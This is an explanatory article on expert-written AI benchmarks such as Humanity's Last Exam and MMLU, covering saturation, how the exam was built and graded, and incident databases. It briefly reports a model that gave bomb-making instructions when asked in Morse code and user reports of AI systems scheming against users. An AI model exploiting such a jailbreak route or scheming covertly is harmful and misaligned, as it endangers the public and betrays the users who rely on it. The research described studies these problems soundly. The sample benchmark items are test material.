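# Expert-written benchmarks of frontier AI capabilities, and whether they anticipate future risks

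## What is an expert-written frontier benchmark?

In artificial intelligence (AI), a benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. In an expert-written benchmark, specialists in the subjects tested write the questions. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time, and a frontier benchmark is one that even those models mostly fail when it first appears. Most of these models are large language models, like the one behind ChatGPT, which learn from enormous amounts of text and write replies to users' messages.

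The best-known benchmark of this kind is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. The non-profit Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a company that prepares data for AI developers, released it in January 2025.

### A question about hummingbirds

The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) printed a handful of sample questions from the exam, including one on bird anatomy, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Hummingbirds have a pair of small oval bones near the tail, each inside the sheet of tendon that attaches a tail muscle. Anatomists call a bone inside a tendon a sesamoid; the human kneecap is one. The question ends: "How many paired tendons are supported by this sesamoid bone?" The model must answer with a number.

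Very few people know that number, and most of those who do have presumably studied the muscle. The answer key, the list of answers that the benchmark counts as correct, has a single number for this question. A model gets the point for giving that number and gets nothing for giving a different one or explaining why the matter is uncertain. Accuracy is the percentage of questions on which a model's answers agree with the key. An answer that agrees with the key is usually right, but if the specialist who wrote the key made a mistake, the benchmark marks a correct answer wrong.

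The hummingbird question is closed-ended, meaning it has one short answer that a computer can check. "Why did hummingbirds evolve this bone?" would be open-ended, and someone who knew the subject would have to judge each answer. Closed-ended questions make it easy to run the same 2,500 items on every new model and compare the scores. They also exclude topics that specialists still argue about and questions that take a page to answer. About a quarter of the exam's questions are multiple-choice, and the rest require an exact short answer, which makes lucky guesses rarer.

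Guessing can still raise a model's score slightly. According to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the exam's main score, like that of most benchmarks, gives no credit for "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by inventing an answer. The exam does separately measure calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

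An accuracy score also has a margin of error, because a benchmark's questions are a sample of those that specialists might have asked. If a model would get half of all such questions right, its score on a 2,500-question benchmark would fall within about two percentage points of 50% in 95% of cases. The margin is wider for smaller benchmarks.

### Saturation

Humanity's Last Exam exists because an earlier benchmark, MMLU, stopped being useful. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) introduced MMLU, which has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. Students collected the questions from free online sources, such as practice papers for medical licensing examinations. Specialists did not write them for the benchmark.

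The test was hard for models in 2020, when most scored close to the 25% that guessing yields on four-option questions. GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, scored 43.9% overall, with 69% on its best subject (US foreign policy) and 26% on its worst (college chemistry). Paid participants with no special training scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts, each working in their own field, would score about 89.8%, making an educated guess where they had no exam results. They expected the test to be "an enduring and informative goalpost".

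The benchmark lasted about four years. Reuters' *AI experts ready 'Humanity's Last Exam' to stump powerful tech* (2024) reports that Anthropic's Claude models scored about 77% in 2023 and nearly 89% a year later. Leading models then passed 90%. Researchers call this saturation, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them.

A saturated test cannot register further progress, partly because few questions are left to gain. MMLU's scored portion has 14,079 questions, so a model at 90% has about 1,400 left. Some of those are out of reach for any model because the answer key is wrong or the question is unclear. Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues checked 5,700 of the questions by hand in 2024 and estimated that 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain an error. A model with perfect knowledge would therefore score below 100%, and the last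 few points that separate strong models may reflect luck, or familiarity with the key's mistakes, as much as knowledge.

The other part of the reason is that the hardest questions in MMLU are only at the level of a professional examination. If a model that scores 92% learned to prove new theorems or design a laboratory experiment, its score would barely change, because no question tests either skill. MMLU therefore can't distinguish between models whose abilities exceed the level of its hardest questions.

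Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned the idea into a number. They take the best score on a benchmark, $s_1$, and the fifth best, $s_5$, and divide the gap between them by its standard error, $SE$, which measures how large a gap chance alone tends to produce:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}, \qquad \text{saturation index} = e^{-R^2}$$

The index is close to 1 when the five models' scores are within the noise of each other, and close to 0 when they are far apart. Values of 0.7 and above count as high saturation. Five models scoring between 90% and 92% on a test of MMLU's size would get an index of about 0.75. On Humanity's Last Exam, the top five scores in the *Nature* paper's table range from 7.8% to 25.3%, which gives an index of about 0.003. Five models could also have similar scores because a test is too hard for all of them, with each scoring around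 5%. Akhtar and colleagues call that stagnation, and use "saturation" only when scores that are close together are also near the benchmark's ceiling.

By this index, 29 of the 60 language benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined had high or very high saturation. The finding that saturation is common, and somewhat more so among older tests, is safer than the exact count, which depends on how $SE$ is calculated. The formula uses the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. With the full number, a two-point gap on 14,079 questions would be much larger than chance would explain. When Akhtar and colleagues recalculated the index with the full number, the ranking of benchmarks from most to least saturated barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same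 category.

Models that reach the ceiling of a sound test have mastered what it covers, so saturation is not in itself a defect. MMLU recorded a real change, as models went from near-random guessing to the benchmark's estimated expert level in about four years. After that, it could not measure how much further they improved.

### From MMLU to Humanity's Last Exam

MMLU itself replaced easier benchmarks. Models outscored people on GLUE, a set of language-comprehension tasks from 2018, within about a year. Researchers built a harder version, SuperGLUE, in 2019, and models roughly matched people on that after about another year. MMLU therefore tested subjects that people have to study, rather than everyday language.

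When models neared the maximum score on MMLU too, benchmark makers asked specialists to write new questions. GPQA (2023) consists of graduate-level science questions whose answers are hard to find by searching the web. FrontierMath (2024) consists of original mathematics problems, some of which would take a specialist hours or days. New questions are also less prone than collected ones to contamination, which is the presence of test questions in a model's training data. A question that has been on the internet for years has probably appeared there along with its answer, so the model may be reciting the answer. To check for this, benchmark makers can keep some questions private, as a held-out set, and see whether models do noticeably worse on those than on the public ones.

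Dan Hendrycks, the lead author of the MMLU paper and director of the Center for AI Safety, has traced Humanity's Last Exam to a conversation with Elon Musk. According to the account he gave the *New York Times*, repeated in *OpenAI's deep research can complete 26% of Humanity's Last Exam* (McKenna, 2025), Musk looked at MMLU's questions, called them undergraduate level, and said, "I want things that a world-class expert could do." This is Hendrycks's own recollection, and both men had a stake in such tests. Hendrycks advised both Scale AI and Musk's AI company, xAI, whose models were later evaluated on them.

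The conversation was not the only prompt for the exam. The organisers publicly called for questions in September 2024, days after OpenAI previewed o1, a model that Hendrycks told Reuters had "destroyed the most popular reasoning benchmarks". Specialists around the world submitted questions, and the organisers sent human reviewers only those that leading models had failed, a rule known as a model filter. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes the exam as intended to be the last academic test of its closed-ended kind, but "far from the last benchmark" for AI. The first models tested scored below 10%; by November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was correctly answering 80.2% of a refined subset of 1,000 questions.

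### Capability, propensity and risk

According to Hendrycks, Musk complained that the questions were too easy, which had nothing to do with danger. The *Nature* paper, however, presents the exam as a common reference point for scientists and policymakers that would allow better-informed discussion of "potential risks", among other things. A member of the exam team, in an article from Texas A&M University (2026), called benchmarks the foundation for "measuring progress and identifying risks". There are several steps between a score on hummingbird anatomy and a risk to anyone, and it helps to have separate terms for them.

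*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) defines a capability as something a system would reliably succeed at if it "tried". The definition doesn't depend on whether a program tries in the human sense. A test measures performance, and a model may perform below its capability because the question was badly phrased, or because it had too little time or lacked a tool it needed. A correct answer is therefore fairly good evidence of a capability, but a wrong answer is weaker evidence that the model lacks it.

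*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines propensity as what a model tends to do. Two models may be equally able to write a program that breaks into a computer, but one may refuse nearly every such request while the other complies. Propensities can also affect how well a model does ordinary work. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of risk aversion, where a system with far too little acts recklessly, one with too much is paralysed, and both fail at tasks within their ability.

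Knowing one of these quantities does not give the other. *PropensityBench* (2025) puts models in situations where they can choose to use simulated dangerous tools, and records how often they do so. It found a correlation of about 0.10 between safe behaviour and a general ranking of model quality, so differences in quality account for roughly 1% of the variation in safety. The ranking was not an expert-written exam, so the figure does not carry over exactly to such exams, but it gives little reason to expect a clever model to be either safe or dangerous.

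Propensity can also depend on small details of a request. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a statement of research aims from an international group of AI safety researchers, mentions a system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code. People discovered this only after its release. The model already had the knowledge, but the tests before release had not found the wording that brought it out. The statement's successor, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), warns that most evaluations of AI risk tend to underestimate the worst case.

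Risk is how likely harm in the world is and how bad it would be. It depends on a model's capability and propensity, and on factors outside the model, such as who has access to it, what they want, what else they need and how well others have prepared. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) credits Toby Shevlane and colleagues with separating, in 2023, tests of dangerous abilities from tests of the tendency to use them harmfully. It adds that showing a system can complete a task is little evidence by itself of when the system will attempt it, or whether the circumstances of its use would allow harm.

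Computer security illustrates the difference between capability, propensity and risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes a competition in which an AI agent (a model that acts on a computer by itself) identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. That result shows a capability. Whether the agent would attack a hospital's network on request is a question of propensity. The risk depends partly on who finds the vulnerabilities first, since defenders can repair the ones they find. According to the report, it "remains uncertain" whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

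An expert-written benchmark measures only the capabilities that closed-ended questions can test. Further steps are needed to draw conclusions about risk from its results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap", meaning that results on pre-release tests do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk after release. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may impose ineffective or harmful measures if they act early, but may leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence.

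An expert-written benchmark would ease that dilemma if people could learn of a risk from a rising score early enough to act on it. This is the main reason to care whether these benchmarks can give early warning. Lead time is the interval between a benchmark's warning and the event it warns of. A few months might be enough for a company to add safeguards to a model before release but far too short for a legislature to pass a law. Lead time is useful only if the ability the benchmark measures actually contributes to the harm.

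## Why test for abilities models lack instead of collecting their failures?

People can learn about a danger by testing for it before it causes harm or by recording what went wrong afterwards. A forward-looking test measures an ability that models do not yet have but may acquire, so scores start low and rise if models acquire it. A failure-based test checks whether AI systems repeat errors or harms that other systems have already produced. Humanity's Last Exam counts as forward-looking, although its organisers assembled it from questions that models had failed.

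### Testing before the harm

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, made the case for forward-looking tests at a time when very few tests aimed at catastrophic risks. With some unstated steps filled in, the argument runs:

1. Some harms from AI would be so severe, or so hard to reverse, that the first occurrence would already be a disaster.
2. Safeguards against such harms take months or longer to build.
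3. Incident records contain only harms that have already happened and that somebody reported.
4. So anyone who wants safeguards in place before the first disaster needs some other source of evidence, and tests of what models can do are the obvious one.

The severe harms Shevlane and colleagues have in mind are tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or the outbreak of a war between states. The argument does not cover a chatbot that misstates a shop's refund policy, since the shop can apologise and correct it. Waiting for failures that small and fixing them may well take less effort than trying to predict them.

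Safeguards can take a long time to put in place, even a basic one like requiring developers to report serious incidents. New York's governor signed an AI safety law with that requirement in December 2025, but it doesn't take effect until January 2027. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes that law and a similar one in California as very narrow. Both apply to a handful of developers and cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control. Neither requires anyone to publish the reports, so even the gravest incidents might stay out of the public record.

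Shevlane and colleagues also explain how a developer would get this lead time. Before training a large model, it can test weaker ones, such as its previous models and small experimental versions, to try to forecast what the large one will be able to do. It can then repeat the tests at intervals during training. If the results look bad, it can study the cause, change the training method, train a smaller model or stop. The tests need questions of widely varying difficulty so that researchers can see an ability approaching a dangerous level.

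The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes the same problem from a government's point of view and calls it the "evidence dilemma". Mengesha and colleagues favour better incident records, but they also found some support for the argument. After consulting 42 professionals in AI risk and safety in early 2026, they concluded that their own method of tracking incidents would be of little direct use to people who model threats or test models before release, because those people set their priorities by what models can do and when companies will release them.

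The main difficulty is guessing what to test for. Shevlane and colleagues list nine dangerous capabilities, including computer attacks, deception, acquiring weapons and building new AI systems, but they also say that nobody can foresee every route to disaster. A model could pass the tests for all nine and still be dangerous in some other way. They warn of "overtrust", in which good results give a company a false sense of security and lead it to release a risky model.

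A test can also fail to give advance warning. Some abilities appear only in larger models, so tests on smaller ones can't detect them. Others are present for a while before anyone notices. GPT-3 had existed for many months when researchers showed that it performed much better if prompted to write out its reasoning step by step. Tests without such prompts would have underestimated it.

Testing also has side effects. Contamination, whether deliberate or accidental, can make a score uninformative, and someone who wants a model with dangerous skills could train it on the questions written to test for them.

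These objections make a reassuring test result weak evidence of safety. But incident records are still a poor way to discover a harm that has never occurred, so the argument for testing still holds for the small class of harms it covers. Shevlane and colleagues recommend using both kinds of evidence, with developers monitoring models after release and writing new tests based on what they see.

### What a recorded failure can show

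McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, proposes collecting AI failures out of concern that even well-meaning developers fail to imagine what can go wrong. The proposal follows aviation, where investigators record accidents and near misses in a shared database. McGregor partly credits this practice for an 81-fold fall in aviation deaths per passenger mile since 1970.

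One of McGregor's examples is a woman in China who was wrongly shamed for jaywalking because her picture was on the side of a bus. An engineer designing a self-driving car's vision system might never have thought of that. After reading about it, the engineer can add pictures of people to the safety tests without predicting anything about future AI.

A recorded failure also shows how an error led to harm, which an exam score leaves out. In another of McGregor's cases, a social network's software translated a user's "good morning" as "attack them", and police arrested the user. On a translation benchmark, the same error would be one wrong sentence among thousands.

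Incidents are also evidence of propensity, since they show what a system did in ordinary use. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) collected posts on the social network X in which users described AI systems scheming (roughly, pursuing aims covertly and against the user's wishes). Such posts can show that a behaviour occurs outside the laboratory, but not how often, because many users who see something odd never post about it and professional developers often can't share their transcripts. *Scheming in the wild* concludes that the true rate is almost certainly higher than its data suggest, and that only the AI companies' internal monitoring could establish how much higher.

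A test built from models' failures still requires some guess about the future. Its writer assumes that later systems will fail in similar ways, but AI products can change a great deal while keeping the same name.

### The AI Incident Database

McGregor's paper introduced the AI Incident Database, a public collection that began as a project of the Partnership on AI, an organisation of technology companies and non-profits. According to the database's *Initial Collection Methodology*, a research assistant took two people's lists of links, searched Google for the key words and read whatever looked relevant in the first three pages of results. The assistant left out hypothetical cases and cases that caused no real harm.

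Volunteers now submit most of the material, usually because they happened to read a news article about an incident. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. The editors had built 1,460 incident records from these submissions.

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as a specific event in which an AI system played a part in an alleged harm or near harm. The editors leave out events where the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. A near harm requires outside intervention, such as a bank employee stopping a customer from sending money to a scammer with a cloned voice. A robot detecting its own fault and shutting down usually doesn't qualify. The editors file harms that haven't happened yet as "issues" rather than incidents.

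One incident can include several news reports. The first version of the database had 18 reports on the Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes, partly because people disagreed about how much the technology was to blame. The editors do not settle such disputes, so an entry is a documented allegation about what caused a harm, which is weaker evidence than proof but stronger than an invented scenario.

Most harms never reach a database of AI failures. Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages a harm must pass through to get there. Someone must detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and report it, and then the people who run the database must pick up the report and decide that it fits their definition. If 70% of the harms reaching each stage passed it (an invented figure, for illustration), only about 12% would enter the database.

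The failures that reach incident databases are also unrepresentative. The databases will very probably include a chatbot's shocking reply that goes viral in the United States or a fatal crash of a self-driving car, but probably not a credit-scoring system that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, adds that slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce a reportable event.

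Some harms are not discrete events. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm began to contribute or when the harm ended, and a database editor could count the scandal as one incident or as one for each family.

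All this makes counts hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public interest in AI leads to more reports while growing familiarity makes each failure less newsworthy, and suggests that under-reporting is probably the much larger effect. Mengesha and colleagues searched for conversations in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. But three of the twelve were reports of safety tests and another three described wider patterns, so the estimated number of conversations in 2025 ranged from 10,014 to 110,025. The increase was sixfold counting entries and at least 5,000-fold counting conversations, and neither figure shows whether chatbots had become more dangerous or people were just using them more.

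The bias matters less to someone writing tests, who needs only one well-documented case to start, but it still affects which tests exist. Tests drawn from the database would cover viral chatbot replies and car crashes well but slow or obscure harms poorly, and they would not cover a disaster that has yet to happen.

### Dynabench

Researchers can also produce failures on purpose. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) introduced a website where people try to fool a language model. Each round of successful tricks becomes both a test and training material for the next model.

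One of its first four tasks was natural language inference, which means deciding whether a sentence follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. A participant sees a passage and a target label, such as "contradiction", and tries to write a sentence that contradicts the passage but that the model will label wrongly. Other people check that the participant is right and the model is wrong. Researchers then train a stronger model on data that includes the new examples, put it on the website and repeat the process. Models that scored above 90% on older collections of such questions scored no higher than 50% on examples from the second and third rounds.

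Across the four tasks, 33% to 44% of the examples people wrote fooled the model and passed the check. The hate speech model improved over four rounds of this process, and the last version scored 94% on a separate set of diagnostic tests. So the failures were useful for improving models as well as measuring them.

Kiela and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks. People who are trying to trick a model write unnatural sentences, and one group found that a model trained only on trick questions got worse at ordinary ones, though mixing the two kinds largely solved this. Checked examples cost about a dollar each, compared with 50 to 64 cents for conventional ones, and they take longer to find as models improve. A more basic problem is that the examples depend on the models people were trying to fool. Asked how the method accounts for future models, Kiela and colleagues reply, "Obviously, we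 can't". They hope that a mixture of good current models fails in roughly the same places as later ones will. Dynabench can keep a test from saturating, but it gives little indication of what the next model will be able to do.

### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Google researchers released *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a failure-based test named as a play on Humanity's Last Exam. It measures how reliably the best models do things that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

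The project began with social media posts showing elementary mistakes by new models. The team used these and other sources to identify 23 basic skills, then wrote new prompts for each. A prompt had to be simple, require no special knowledge and make a model's failure look absurd. At least one of five current models also had to fail it at least once in four attempts. For every prompt, the team wrote variants that changed names, word order or details of the picture but kept the task the same.

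Four people then tried each original prompt without a calculator or other aids, and the team dropped the prompt and its variants if fewer than three people succeeded. The team removed many more after an audit for ambiguous wording and wrong answers. This left 136 of the 315 families, each with one original and three variants, for a total of 544 prompts covering 20 of the 23 skills. The team published 112 prompts and held out the other 432.

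Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models six times on every prompt, with no search engine or other tools. If a model gets $c$ of the six runs right, two scores follow:

$$\text{pass@}4 = 1 - \frac{\binom{6-c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}4 = \frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

There are $\binom{6}{4} = 15$ ways to pick four runs out of six. Pass@4 is the share of those picks with at least one correct answer, and pass^4 is the share in which all four are correct. (The caret is part of the name and does not mean a power.) The family scores combine the four prompts, numbered $j = 1$ to $4$:

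$$\text{family pass@}4 = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{4}\left(1 - \text{pass@}4_j\right), \qquad \text{family pass}^{\wedge}4 = \prod_{j=1}^{4} \text{pass}^{\wedge}4_j$$

Family pass@4 is the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts, four on each prompt, while family pass^4 is the chance that all 16 are correct. Suppose a model answers each of the four prompts six times and makes one mistake in the 24 runs. Its family pass@4 is 100%, but its family pass^4 is only 33%, because only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four runs on the prompt it missed once leave out the mistake.

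The table shows the averages for the top five models and two others. OpenAI makes the GPT models, Google makes the Gemini models, and Anthropic makes Claude Fable.

| Model | Single run correct | At least 1 of 16 correct (family pass@4) | All 16 correct (family pass^4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 100% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
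| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 100% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The top five models all reach 100% on family pass@4 and average 85.8% on family pass^4. Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail easy tasks because they lack the ability. The 100% is weak evidence for this, because a model gets full marks for a family if it answers just one of the four prompts correctly in half its runs.

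The models' mistakes mostly cluster on particular prompts rather than occurring by chance. If the top five models' mistakes fell at random across runs, their single-run accuracy of about 97% would give them a family pass^4 of around 60%, but they do much better. Judging by its scores on individual prompts, GPT-6.2 Astra gets about a dozen of the 544 wrong nearly every time and is almost perfect on the rest. When a model fails a family, it usually fails one prompt and solves the other three on every run, so it seems to have the general skill but to have trouble with something in that prompt's wording or picture. Different companies' models often fail the same prompt. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

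Hard exams miss several of these weaknesses. Claude Fable 5.2 scored high on a subset of Humanity's Last Exam but came only ninth on this benchmark. About 73% of all wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. Models also tended to do worse on the skills people did better on, with a correlation of −0.64 in accuracy across 19 skills. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models struggled to count objects, which people found easy. An exam made up only of questions that people find hard is unlikely to reveal such weaknesses.

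More thinking time helped a lot with mathematical and symbolic tasks but hardly at all with visual ones. When the researchers reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its family pass^4 fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones. In 8% of wrong answers, the model had answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle after the writers had changed a key detail.

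The results do not show that people are more reliable. People were right 90.8% of the time on the original prompts that survived the selection, below the top models' single-run scores. Nobody measured people on the variants or on repeated attempts. Someone with a 90.8% chance on each of 16 independent attempts would get all 16 right about a fifth of the time. The prompts were also chosen from known weak spots, so the scores are weak evidence of how often models fail at everyday requests.

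### Two exams made of failures

Humanity's Last Exam also used models to filter its questions, so both exams consist of questions that models of the time got wrong. The contrast between forward-looking and failure-based tests is therefore only partial.

The two exams differ in what their makers thought a failure meant. Kelly and colleagues chose tasks that a good model ought to manage already, so they treat a wrong answer as a defect. The questions in Humanity's Last Exam require knowledge and reasoning that models did not yet have, and the exam is forward-looking only because people expected later models to answer them. Those models arrived quickly. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reported a score of 48.4% for Google's Gemini 3, which newer models have since overtaken. If scores had stayed below 10%, the exam would have been a list of things that models could not do in 2024.

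Even so, the exam is forward-looking in a narrower sense than Shevlane and colleagues intended. They start with a way people could be harmed and ask which abilities it would require. The exam's organisers accepted questions from any academic subject, including questions with no connection to a harm, such as the one about hummingbird tendons.

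## How was Humanity's Last Exam made?

The question about hummingbird tendons entered Humanity's Last Exam only after six AI models got it wrong and human reviewers approved it. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed questions. Most were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees.

### Rules and rewards

The organisers advertised for questions in September 2024, with a deadline of 1 November. The Center for AI Safety's announcement, *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam*, strongly recommended that contributors be doctoral students or above, or have at least five years' experience in a technical job. In early trials, undergraduates had mostly written questions that were too easy. The organisers advised contributors that if an ordinary undergraduate could understand a question, a leading model could probably answer it.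 At that stage they planned for at least 1,000 questions, according to BusinessWorld's *AI experts ready 'Humanity's Last Exam' to stump powerful technology*.

Contributors had to submit each question with its answer, a detailed solution, its academic subject, and their own name and institution. Questions had to be precise and solvable, with answers that other experts would accept and that nobody could find with a quick web search. They also had to be the contributor's own work, though Phan and colleagues accepted questions that combined published facts in a non-trivial way or drew on unpublished research. Teachers could reuse questions from their own exams if the questions were not public.

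Most questions require graduate-level expertise, but the rules also allowed very specific facts, such as historical details and local customs. A wrong answer can therefore mean that a model reasoned badly or just that it lacked an obscure fact.

Answers had to be short, and multiple-choice questions needed at least five options. The organisers banned open-ended questions and matters of interpretation. They also banned content about weapons of mass destruction and, in the announcement, extended the ban to cyberweapons and all of virology. They planned to publish most of the questions and presumably did not want to spread knowledge of weapons. The exam therefore does not directly test the knowledge that worries governments most.

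Contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Most accepted questions won no money, but anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper. The Center for AI Safety promised to list people with more accepted questions higher among the authors, which rewarded quantity as well as quality.

### The model filter

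The submission website tested each question on several leading models before a contributor submitted it. Questions with pictures went to four models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Text-only questions also went to o1-mini and o1-preview, two OpenAI models that could not process images.

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the exam's *Nature* paper, gives the exact rule in its methods section. For an exact-match question, which requires the model to write the answer itself, every model had to fail. For a multiple-choice question, all but one had to fail, because a model can guess the right option. The hummingbird question is text-only and has a numerical answer, so all six models had to fail it.

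If six models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right about 74% of the time. A rule that allowed no correct answers would therefore reject most questions that the models could only guess at. Allowing one correct answer keeps about 66% of those questions.

The main text of the same paper gives a different rule, that the models had to do worse on average than random guessing. The exam's leaderboard page, which Scale AI runs, says the models could do no better than chance. The three rules can give different results for a question with five options, where random guessing succeeds 20% of the time. If one of six models answers correctly, the success rate is 17% and the question passes under all three rules. If the question has a picture and one of four models answers correctly, the rate is 25% and the question passes only under the rule in the methods section. That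 rule is the most specific of the three and the one the organisers told contributors to follow.

The website logged more than 70,000 attempts, and the models failed to answer about 13,000 questions correctly. Contributors probably submitted far fewer than 70,000 distinct questions, because they could revise a question and try again. The organisers encouraged revision when a model had reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. For example, a contributor could add answer options to make a lucky guess less likely.

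### Human review

Scale AI trained reviewers from Outlier, its platform for specialists who help train and test AI models. All had a graduate degree in their field, and they chose which submissions in that field to review. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, in which reviewers scored it against standard criteria and suggested improvements. This round was mainly meant to help the many contributors who were academics with little experience of writing questions for a computer to mark.

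In the second round, the organisers and expert reviewers chose from the questions that had done well in the first. A diagram in the *Nature* paper shows the 13,000 submissions narrowed to 6,000 candidates, and then to the final public set of 2,500 and a separate private set.

Reviewers did not have to fully verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. In that time, a reviewer of the hummingbird question could check that it had a single short answer and that the solution made sense. Confirming the number of tendons could take much longer, since it might mean finding a specialised anatomical study or dissecting a bird. In general, few people can check the exam's hardest questions quickly. A reviewer's approval is therefore good evidence that a question followed the rules but weaker evidence that its answer is right. Later audits found many disputed answers.

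Phan and colleagues stated the five-minute limit in the first version of their paper and asked the public to help find mistakes. In the *Nature* version, they still acknowledge that reviewers did not have to check solutions fully, but they no longer mention the time limit.

### Corrections after release

The first public version, released in January 2025, had 3,000 questions. Soon afterwards, Scale AI announced a "bug bounty", which offered to pay people for finding major errors, but not typos. If several people reported the same error, the first to report it had priority. The organisers checked each report by hand and consulted the question's author when appropriate.

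Under the bounty's terms, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety alone decided whether a report was valid and whether it deserved a reward, and they disqualified anyone who posted an error publicly. The ban on public posting kept questions and answers from spreading online, but it also discouraged open argument about the answer key. The organisers promised to publish a list of the reported errors. The bounty closed on 21 March 2025.

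The organisers also looked for questions that a model could answer by searching the web. They ran models with and without search, and flagged any question that a model answered correctly only with search. The models with search were versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, along with Sonar, from the search company Perplexity. People then examined each flagged question and removed it if the answer was easy to find. Better search systems may find answers that these models missed. A search can also now turn up the answer key itself, because there are public copies of the exam.

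The exam had 2,700 public questions before the last of these removals and 2,500 when the organisers finalised it on 3 April 2025. They may have removed more than 200, because they replaced some of the removed questions with others from a backup pool. They report that models scored about the same before and after the changes.

### Marking by machine

The model being tested receives each question with an instruction to give an explanation, a final answer, and a confidence level from 0% to 100%. A second model, the judge, compares the final answer with the answer key. The organisers used GPT-4o as the judge for the first results and later switched to OpenAI's o3-mini.

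An exact-match question needs a judge because the same answer can take several forms. A program that only compared text would mark "0.5" wrong if the answer key had "1/2". The judge treats them as the same and also accepts numerical answers within a small margin of error.

The judge is instructed not to solve the problem or argue for a different answer. This stops it from grading by its own answer on subjects where it may be unreliable, but it also prevents the judge from correcting a mistake in the answer key.

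Two judges may also grade borderline answers differently, such as a number rounded to fewer digits than the one in the answer key. Scale AI therefore encourages anyone who reports a score to state which judge and instructions they used.

### Calibration error

The confidence levels make it possible to measure calibration. A well-calibrated model that states 70% confidence on a set of questions gets about 70% of them right, in the example given by Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*

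The exam's measure is the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, using code from *PixMix*, a 2022 paper on image recognition by Hendrycks and others. The calculation sorts a model's answers by stated confidence and divides them into groups. Let $n$ be the total number of answers and $n_b$ the number in group $b$. Within that group, $\text{conf}_b$ is the average stated confidence and $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of answers that are correct. Then:

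$$\text{RMS calibration error} = \sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\left(\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right)^2}$$

Squaring the differences gives large ones extra weight. It also prevents overconfidence in one group from cancelling out underconfidence in another.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states 90% confidence on 80 of them and gets 8 right, then states 40% confidence on the other 20 and gets 2 right. Its accuracy is 10% in both groups, so the differences are 0.8 and 0.3:

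$$\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.8^2 + 0.2 \times 0.3^2} = \sqrt{0.53} \approx 0.73$$

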